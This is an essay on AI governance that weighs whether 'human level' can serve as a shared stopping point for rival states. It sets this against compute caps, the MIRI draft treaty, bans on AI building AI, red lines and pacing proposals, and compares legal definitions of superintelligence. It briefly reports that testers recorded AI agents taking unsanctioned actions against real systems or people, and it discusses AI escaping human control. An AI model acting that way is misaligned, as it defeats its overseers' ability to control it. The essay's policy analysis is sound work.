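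Rivals face a problem beyond getting used to things. In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) ask why countries punish the use of chemical weapons but have no comparable rule against killing, say, more than 1 per cent of a population. In their model, two countries each estimate the harm, with some error, and each wants to impose sanctions only if the other does. In one example, a country gets a payoff of 4 if both impose sanctions or neither does, 2 if only the other does, and 0 if it acts alone. It should therefore impose sanctions only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

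Suppose the two countries plan to act on any estimate above 1 per cent, and one of them gets an estimate barely above that. The other's estimate is about equally likely to be above or below 1 per cent, so there is only about a 50 per cent chance that it will act. The first country therefore does not act. The other can predict this, so it also requires a higher estimate, which gives the first a reason to require one higher still. This continues until neither country would act on any estimate. If the payoffs favour acting, the threshold falls instead, until both countries would punish whatever their estimates.

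A yes-or-no question doesn't have this problem if the evidence is good enough. In another of the paper's examples, a fifth of cases involve the banned act and each of two observers is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An observer who detects the act can be 79 per cent sure that the other has detected it too, which is enough to justify responding.

The model also covers cases in between. With ten possible levels of harm and errors of up to one level, a threshold can hold if the confidence each country needs is between a third and two-thirds. With 20 levels and errors of up to two, that range shrinks to between 40 and 60 per cent. A threshold therefore holds in fewer situations when the steps are finer.

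Hoffman and colleagues argue that people grant rights to every human, but not to especially clever chimpanzees, because people who enforce a rule together can coordinate on species but not on intelligence. On this view, a rule based on "human level" should be much harder to enforce than one based on being human, because human level is a point on a continuum rather than a category. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and computer simulations, and they did not test the argument on people.

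### An illustration: a large step and a small one

In an invented example, two rivals have each agreed to a limit and follow the rule "I hold if you hold". Each measures the other's best system and stops holding back if it sees a breach. Their measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

If systems exist only at level 1 (within the limit) and level 3 (over it), a rival that treats any reading above 2 as a breach will misjudge about 2 per cent of cases, because each level is two standard deviations from the cutoff. If a breach can instead be a step from 1.0 to 1.1, the best cutoff is 1.05, which is a tenth of a standard deviation from each level. A rival that uses it will misjudge about 46 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

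| Chance that | Levels 1 and 3 | Levels 1.0 and 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival misjudges the other's system | 2% | 46% |
| At least one rival sees a breach when both are complying | 4.5% | 71% |
| A second observer also sees a breach, if the first has seen one | 96% | 50% |

The last row assumes that two observers measure the same system independently and that it is equally likely to be at either level.

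With the small step, two rivals who both want the agreement and keep to it have a 71 per cent chance of a false alarm the first time they check. Under "I hold if you hold", one false alarm is enough to end the restraint. A third country that saw a breach would not know whether its allies had seen it too.

The rivals could be more lenient and react only to readings above 2, which would cut false alarms to about 2 per cent for each rival. But a rival that built a system at level 1.5 would then have an 84 per cent chance of provoking no reaction, and both rivals would know this.

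### Where the small-steps argument can fail

The second premise is the weak point, because many small steps add up to a large one. In the illustration, 20 steps of 0.1 take a system from level 1 to level 3. Anyone who compares it with the original level, instead of with the previous model, will probably notice. So rivals should measure against a fixed baseline. They will then detect a large breach eventually, but they still won't know which of the 20 steps to react to, and they need to react at the same one.

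Hoffman and colleagues describe some ways to make a threshold hold:

- Everyone can use the same measurement. Harvard students could have a rule about wearing flip-flops only when the large thermometer over Harvard Square reads 95 or more, because they all see the same number. A joint testing body could publish one score for each AI system. The score might be wrong, but both rivals would see it on the same side of the line.
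- The parties can commit in advance to what they will do. A treaty might set a penalty that applies automatically above a certain score.
- One party can enforce the threshold alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a polluter without first guessing whether anybody else will. A state that controlled the supply of advanced chips might be able to do something similar.

The first two are difficult for rivals, who have reasons to hide what they know and to break their promises. Better measurement would help, but it could take many measurements. In the illustration, cutting the error for the small step to 2 per cent would mean averaging 400 independent ones.

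Rivals might also have more reason to react as AI becomes more dangerous. If this effect is strong enough, it can support a single threshold in the model, though Hoffman and colleagues say such exceptions tend to be unstable. The payoffs determine where that threshold falls, so fear of AI could produce a stopping place unrelated to human level.

The small-steps argument also assumes that progress is gradual. If a developer trained a far more capable system in one go, the crossing would be obvious. But this is close to Bostrom's train, which leaves little time to respond. So his argument and the small-steps argument can't both apply in full to the same crossing. A limit at human level would have the best chance if AI improved in jumps large enough to see, with enough time between them for rivals to stop.

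### Stopping when AI is most valuable

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues against people who want to pause AI later rather than now. They think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous until it passes human level, and that human-level systems could help with safety research. Dickens counts a system as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans.

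His main objection is that such a system would be worth an enormous amount of money, so developers would have every incentive to continue and their lobbyists would fight any pause. He also expects AI that can speed up safety research to speed up capability research even more, because progress in capability is easier to measure and AI tends to be better at tasks with measurable results. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do work that once took a team of PhDs, a ban will be harder to enforce. By then, AI may also have changed the economy so much that plans made beforehand no longer work.

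Dickens adds that developers who plan to build up a lead and then use it for safety at the last moment probably won't judge the risk rationally under pressure. Pausing would certainly lose them profits, while the disaster they risk by continuing is uncertain, and somebody else may cause it even if they pause.

The other four arguments are reasons to think rivals would struggle to find the same line, whereas Dickens gives reasons why they might not want to stop at it. A conspicuous landmark doesn't help if each side gains by breaking any shared limit, and reaching human level might put them in that position by increasing the gain from going further.

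Reaching human level may not make the temptation to continue much stronger. A company that stops there can keep its systems and sell their work, so it gives up only the extra value of the next system. It also has more to lose if the next one goes wrong. One commenter on *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* suggests an "AI summer" in which people pause fundamental research and enjoy the benefits of the AI they already have. Such a pause would be more attractive with human-level systems than with weaker ones. The temptation to continue is strongest where a small lead is decisive, as it might be in a war or in AI research.

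Dickens also says, as a counterpoint, that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it far more if it takes their jobs, so mass unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes it will, and he concedes in a footnote that AI may have reached human level anyway by the time governments are ready to pause "as soon as possible".

For the anger to produce a limit between rivals, it would have to affect both governments at about the same time and turn against AI development. People who have lost their jobs may demand that employers stop using AI, and a government could agree to that while its laboratories and armed forces kept building more capable systems.

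## The case for drawing the line somewhere else

Rivals could agree that they need a shared limit and still think human level is the wrong one. People have proposed stopping at the level of today's most capable systems, capping the computation that goes into a model, forbidding AI that builds AI, banning specific capabilities and behaviours, and slowing the whole field. Schelling's test for a limit was whether each side would expect the other to recognise it, and some of these proposals do better on that test than human level does.

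### Stopping where everyone stands

A stop-now rule forbids building anything more capable than the best existing system. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that includes a temporary stop. The bill would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, alongside the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders wants, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026).

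The main argument for stopping now is that nobody knows where the danger starts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who slows from 90 km/h to 50 is still heading for an edge he can't see, so he needs to stop the car. On this view, rivals know they have survived getting this far, but they can't pick a later landmark just short of the danger because they can't tell where the danger begins.

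"Stop now" is also about as simple as a rule can be, and it doesn't require anyone to define intelligence. Armies that agree to a ceasefire often halt where they stand, because any other line would require one of them to withdraw.

Unlike a river, the present frontier of AI capability moves. If one government proposes a stop in September and its rival agrees in December, they may have different systems in mind. Their own best systems may also differ in capability. Requiring each side to freeze its own best system would keep the weaker side behind. If the limit is instead the best system anywhere, the weaker side can keep building until it catches up, while the leader waits. The leader therefore has a reason to prefer the first reading, and its rival the second.

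They would also have to agree on what to stop, because a company could announce a stop, keep to it, and barely slow down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. But the company's other research continued, and Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

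Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Pausing first is close to Schelling's tacit bargaining, because the pause itself conveys the proposal. But if China ignored it, the United States could not pause for long without losing its lead. The researchers who drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

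### A number of calculations

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by six. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

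A compute limit forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. That amount is a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability people want to limit. Compute has major advantages as a proxy, because developers everywhere count it in the same unit and can estimate the total before they start training. Nobody has to judge whether a model's strengths in some areas make up for its weaknesses in others.

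Round numbers help rivals find the same limit. If two governments each had to guess the other's figure, neither would guess 3.7 × 10²⁵. Powers of ten stand out, as 1 per cent did when governments shared the cost of UNRRA. But lawmakers have already used more than one power of ten. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative American blog hostile to the company, gives 10²⁵ for the European Union and 10²⁶ for California and New York. It adds that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated sample legislation with a threshold of 10²⁵, although today's most advanced models take about 10²⁷. Aguirre's proposed cap is also 10²⁷.

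These laws are a precedent for using compute to decide which models face extra rules, but not for a ban, because a developer that exceeds the threshold takes on duties and can continue training.

A compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the rate Aguirre cites, within about two and a half years a developer could stay under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and train a system that now takes 10²⁶. The cap would then allow systems it was meant to prevent. Developers can also get around a cap on training by using more computation when the model runs, or by dividing one training run into stages and counting each stage separately.

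A training run at 1.05 times the compute limit looks the same from outside as one at 0.95, so inspectors would need meters on the chips to tell them apart. A run at a hundred times the limit would be easier to detect because it needs far more chips, far more time, or both. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that the narrow chip supply chain also gives governments leverage over anyone who wants to attempt a run that large.

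### A limit well short of the danger

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt AI development long before superintelligence, and before anyone creates a system that could automate AI research.

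Their draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and nobody monitors the run.

Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (advanced AI chips made by Nvidia) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems, including those that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

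Scher and colleagues chose such low numbers because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and they consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would exceed the limit.

The low ceiling also makes a serious breach easier to recognise. If today's leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a government training a new one by the same methods would have to exceed the limit a thousandfold, which is too much to explain away as a rounding error. Smaller breaches would still be possible. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The restriction on unmonitored chips would therefore slow secret training but not prevent it.

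The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If they become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁷ runs in about seven and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. This limit is much less definite than the one on training, because coalition members could disagree about which research advances towards superintelligence and which merely makes existing systems cheaper to run. Violations would also be harder to detect, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, without the power and space that AI chips need. The coalition would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find them.

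The parties could also change the thresholds, both during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. They would need to lower the cap over time, because a cap that never falls gives less protection every year. But in Schelling's example, a negotiator who drops from 50 per cent to 49 leads the other side to expect 48, and a government that agrees to raise the cap once will similarly face pressure to raise it again. A rule that only allowed the cap to fall would avoid this, though it would be harder to get governments to sign.

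Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that industry would bear costs and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Rivals would also have no special reason to think of the paper's 10²⁴ limit unprompted. It would have to become a focal point through negotiation, by being named in the treaty.

### No AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Scher and colleagues worry that once AI can automate this research, a feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A ban on AI that builds AI would target this feedback loop rather than a level of intelligence.

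A rule that people may use AI for medicine, teaching or weather forecasting, but not to build AI, also sounds all-or-none. It resembles the American decision to send the French equipment but no troops in Indochina. Officials on both sides of the Pacific are already familiar with the idea of AI building AI. Hot Air reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement.

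However, companies have been crossing this line for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. In a later passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement as a yes-or-no matter and calls it "a broad spectrum of activities". The most routine of these include using AI to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on chips more efficient. At the far end is what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

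The strictest and loosest bans both have problems. Forbidding all AI assistance would be clear, but every company would have to give up tools its engineers use daily, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had. Forbidding only full recursive self-improvement would require little change from companies today, but a company could comply by employing one person to approve whatever the AI proposed. This ban would also leave little safety margin, because it would allow everything just short of full recursive self-improvement.

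Rivals could agree to limit the automation of AI research partway, by forbidding AI from choosing which experiments to run, from starting a training run, or from changing the software that trains its successor. Each is a reasonable place to stop, but like the roads in Schelling's example, none stands out from the others. AI research also takes place on a company's own computers and can look much like other programming, so a rival would probably need inspectors or informants inside the company to detect a breach.

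### Lists of things AI must never do

In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. Governments would decide the final list, but the organisers suggested examples. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

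The best items on a list of specific AI prohibitions are excellent focal points. "No AI may launch a nuclear weapon" bans everything in a narrow category, and it draws on a distinction governments have observed since 1945 between nuclear weapons and all others. A general who gave an AI that authority would know he had crossed the line. "No AI that can significantly improve itself" is a weaker focal point because people can disagree about what counts as "significantly".

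Governments find it easier to ban uses than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in places that have no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there addressed uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that enforcement of a use ban has to wait until somebody causes harm. Waiting may be acceptable for surveillance, but it is little use against a system that people can no longer control.

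Bans on capabilities and behaviours could take effect earlier, but they could also weaken sooner. The same study notes that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. If a red line forbade such action, its parties would have to decide whether an accident in a test counts as a breach, and each accident they excused would make the next easier to excuse.

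A list of red lines has one advantage over a single limit. Rivals who can't agree on limits to self-improvement can still agree on limits to nuclear launch, and a breach of one item needn't discredit the others. The disadvantage is that two governments could each endorse "red lines" with different lists in mind. The items they agree on most easily may also be the least relevant to a race to build more capable AI, since a company can keep building while its government honours a ban on autonomous nuclear launch. Researchers also question whether red lines can be made precise.

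### Limits on speed

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Amodei called for pacing in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to give risk prevention time to keep up.

On 30 November, he followed this with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

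Of the five principles in his outline, two set limits and three would help outsiders see what a company is doing. Those three would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit the models to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with roughly the access of an employee.

Amodei proposes two restrictions. The first is a waiting period in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The second would let an agency block a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on compute, but he proposes no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide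 leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because people and older models keep working during it. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of work with existing tools, and the newest model makes the work go 1.5 times as fast. A company that uses the newest model straight away finishes in 80 days. One that waits 60 days does half the work at the old speed and the other half in 40 days, so it finishes in 100 days, 20 days later. If the new model speeds up work by a factor *s*, a wait of *W* days causes a delay of *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the work lasts longer than the wait. The delay approaches the full length of the wait as models become better at research. So a waiting period would slow companies most when AI is accelerating most, which is also when they would gain most from cheating.

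Lifland used a more elaborate model and got similar estimates. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

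Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He calculates that over six generations of models it would add up to a delay of at most 84 days, a figure that assumes no progress during each wait. Lifland thinks a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay his two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

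A waiting period has an advantage as a focal point because rivals could easily count the days. But one company has already proposed 14, 60 and 90 days, and none of these is the obvious choice. The wait also applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so it has the small-steps problem too. A developer could release ten small improvements and claim that none was significant. The thresholds have the same problem, and they also require agreement about how much safety is enough.

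Within one country, regulators could avoid some of this, because an agency that can enforce a threshold alone doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. But companies could still weaken the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on social media, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. According to the site, that bill would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That threshold is much weaker than the one in Amodei's essay.

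OpenAI published a different version of the idea on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". This keeps humans as the reference point but lets AI exceed them by a margin that can grow as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. OpenAI gives no figure for the first limit. It suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

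A shared score could give rivals a number to coordinate on. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Two companies could both promise not to go "too far" beyond human capability without a common way to measure how far they had gone.

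### How the limits compare

A human-level limit appeals to the public because the slogan is simple and people in many walks of life recognise the idea, but they disagree about which humans and which tasks to use as the standard. AI can approach the limit in small steps, nobody has yet kept to it, and a rival would have to test a system to discover a breach. AI below human level can also escape its makers' control, so the limit may leave no safety margin.

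A compute cap far below the frontier seems the strongest alternative for rivals who fear losing control of AI. Inspectors could detect a large breach, and the cap would leave room for mistakes about where the danger begins. But governments would have to agree on a number and keep lowering it as algorithms improve, or restrict research on algorithms. A ban on AI-controlled nuclear launch is a better Schelling point, but it would do little to stop the race. Speed limits on AI development restrict companies the least and could be useful under a national regulator, but two rival governments would struggle to verify each other's pace.

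| Limit | Only one of its kind? | Simple? | Discrete? | Precedent | Would both sides recognise it? | Is a breach visible? | Margin before the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human level | No, many versions | As a slogan | No | None | The idea, but not its location | Only through testing | Small or none |
| Stop now | No, "now" keeps moving | Yes | In form | Brief company pauses | Leader and follower may differ | Large training runs, but not research | The most available without going back |
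| Compute cap near the frontier | No, several powers of ten | Yes | No | Laws that impose duties, not bans | The unit, but not the number | If it is large | Unknown, and shrinking |
| MIRI draft agreement | No, its number needs a treaty | The cap is, the research rules are not | Only for frontier-sized runs | None for a ban | The cap, once agreed | Large runs, but not research | Large, but shrinking |
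| No AI that builds AI | No, many stages | As a slogan | Only at the extremes | Current practice goes against it | The idea, but not its location | Only from inside | Small if it bans only "full RSI" |
| Red lines | Some items are | Some items are | Uses more than capabilities | Strong for nuclear weapons | Some items | Often only after harm | Varies by item |
| Speed limits | No, several periods and thresholds | The wait is, the thresholds are not | No | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Unclear without a shared measure | Mostly from inside | Shrinks more slowly |

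## Can "human level" be defined so that rivals read it alike?

Supporters of a limit at human level think everyone already knows roughly where that level is. Critics expect each side to define it to suit its own systems. Researchers and lawmakers have written several definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence since 2023, and comparing them shows how closely people with similar aims agree.

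### What a definition has to settle

An AI system that writes better than the median adult may still write much worse than a professional novelist, and "human level" could mean either standard. It could also mean the best person at each task, a standard that no single person meets, or an organised group. Nobody can design an airliner alone, but a company of several thousand people can. An AI system that designs airliners is therefore superhuman if the definition compares it with individuals, but only human level if the definition compares it with companies.

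Definitions also differ in how many tasks they include. Most cover only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

Whether a model counts as human level can depend on its speed, its cost and the number of copies running, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 per cent of the time and a professional solves it 80 per cent of the time. If the developer runs the model ten times, and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. The model then does better than the professional, as long as someone can recognise the right answer. A company that can pay for ten attempts at each problem therefore has a system above human level, while a company with the same model that can pay for only one attempt does not.

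Tools raise a similar question. Professionals use calculators and reference books, so it seems unfair to test a model without them. A model with a web browser, a file for its notes and a program that checks its work can do far more than the model alone, and its owner can add these tools after the inspectors have left. A definition therefore has to specify whether it covers only the system as tested or also what somebody could easily turn it into.

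Better measurement would not resolve these choices. Suppose two governments compare a system with people on 100 equally weighted tasks and agree on every result:

| Compared with | Tasks on which the system is better | About equal | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The median adult | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| A typical professional | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| The best person at each task | 15 | 10 | 75 |

These numbers are invented, but current systems typically have uneven profiles like this one, which researchers call jagged capability. A rule against AI that exceeds humans on most tasks forbids this system if "humans" means median adults and permits it if "humans" means professionals. If the rule instead covers AI that matches or exceeds humans on most tasks, the count against professionals rises from 40 to 65, and the rule forbids the system under both definitions.

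### Two scales from researchers

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). It grades a general system by how it compares with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers.

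This scheme specifies which humans AI is compared with, but a limit at human level could be set at any of four places in it. Rivals would have to choose among them, much as Schelling's respondents did on the map with many houses. Morris and colleagues also left the list of tasks to later work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a single target, "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

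Two governments could read that score the same way, which makes it the closest thing so far to a shared measure. But a limit based on it could miss superintelligence, because the score measures how much of a person's range a system covers and doesn't register progress beyond that range. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proved major new theorems would gain none. GPT-5 had no points for storing long-term memories. A system with that same weakness and full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent and fall short of AGI, even if it was far better than any human at several of the other nine abilities.

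### The American wording changed in three weeks

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, as Axios noted. Their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". The ban would also cover systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

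The sponsors were inconsistent even on that day. Their press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". A system that equals people without surpassing them would break the rule in the summary but not the one in the press release.

By the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they had settled on the narrower idea. Common Dreams quotes their definition as "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", with the clause about disempowering humanity as an alternative. The bill's text seems to use the later wording on both points, since *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or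 tasks.

In the table of 100 tasks, a government that compared AI with professionals would have banned the system under the first wording and allowed it under the second. "Most" is also more precise than "a broad range", because it suggests more than half, whereas 20 tasks out of 100 might count as a broad range. But someone still has to decide what counts as one domain. Suppose a system beats people in only two of ten domains, mathematics and programming. If its critics split those two into twelve specialities and leave the other eight whole, the system beats people in most domains, 12 out of 20.

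A third combination had been before the Senate for a year in S. 2938, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains". The system must also be able to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The bill would have the Department of Energy test for such systems and wouldn't ban them outright.

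None of these American definitions specifies which humans it means. Reporters then shortened them further. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without mentioning domains. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* argued that people can reconstruct a real focal point from a garbled version. Someone who read only the AP story could work out that the bill was about AI smarter than people, but not whether a system had to beat them at everything or at just over half of what they do.

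The word "superintelligence" has also become less reliable. The day before the bill's introduction, Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would write "super intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence", so an American official who now agrees to talks about super intelligence may mean all of AI.

### Defining superintelligence by its effects

British campaigners have tried to avoid any comparison with human ability. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the American and British bills as parts of one movement, but their definitions have little in common.

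A draft of the British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). An MP introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, and the introduced text may differ from the draft.

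ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal by the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

These definitions track the danger much more closely than a test of cognitive ability does. They also specify which humans to compare the system with, since the opponent is an organised state. It makes no difference whether a system defeats the army through intelligence, speed or numbers.

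However, nobody can safely run a direct test of whether an AI system could subvert a government. Assessors would have to predict whether it could, and two rivals who disagree about how AI works would predict differently. The wording is also ambiguous. The draft bill joins its four authorities with "and", so a court would have to decide whether a system that can disable the police but not the army is superintelligent. The amendment joins its three effects in the same way.

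The draft bill deals with the problem of prediction by requiring developers to take precautions against "material" improvements in four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it meaningful on the available evidence. The minister may publish numerical thresholds, but they would count only as evidence.

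This definition of "material" sets no fixed baseline, so it has the small-steps problem. The draft also makes it an offence to automate AI research, punishable by up to life in prison. An AI system counts as automating research only if it shapes the work and no person has approved its plans before each material stage. An employee who approves everything might again be enough to avoid the offence. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the precursor skills, but it has no matching phrase for research.

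An effects-based limit is also difficult to apply between rivals, because armed forces buy weapons to neutralise other armed forces. If Washington and Beijing agreed to build nothing that could defeat either state's military, each would have a reason to interpret the rule strictly for the other's systems and loosely for its own.

### GPT-6 Astra under seven definitions

The sponsors' summary of 3 September would have banned GPT-6 Astra if it matches humans, as OpenAI's president suggested it might. The wording they introduced three weeks later would ban it only if it exceeded humans in most domains.

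| Definition | Key words | Would it cover Astra? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Levels of AGI*, top level | "outperforms 100% of humans" | Probably not. It would belong at a lower level, and which one depends on the tasks. |
| *A Definition of AGI* | "a well-educated adult" | Only with full marks, which would require it to store new long-term memories. |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | "match or exceed", "a broad range" | Probably, at least in comparison with the median adult. |
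| The same sponsors, 23 September | "exceeds", "most domains" | It depends on which humans and how one counts domains. |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | "match or exceed", "most domains" | It depends on the same questions, on how long it must work alone, and on "potentially". |
| UK draft bill | "neutralise, displace, circumvent" | Probably not, but work to improve it might be an offence. |
| UK amendment | "escape human oversight" and two other effects | Probably not, if it must be capable of all three. |

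The entry for the UK draft bill depends on the precursor skills. If Astra is meaningfully better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems, the draft would presume that its development carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI had acted unreasonably given that risk.

American commentators have disagreed about the Sanders–Casar bill in this way. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026), a software blogger who keeps his own table of benchmark results, wrote in October 2026 that no AI on the market met the bill's definition. He argued that the best language models still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. The following month, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that by the sponsors' own account, AI already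 in use has the traits the bill would ban.

They may have been thinking of different parts of the bill. Ganglani points out that the word "or" joins two tests, one of general ability and one of catastrophic risk. A narrow system that could design a pathogen might fail the risk test without being generally intelligent. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, claims that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. So a reader who believed the sponsors could conclude that today's models were already close to failing the risk test, while one who looked at general ability could conclude that they were nowhere near failing the ability test.

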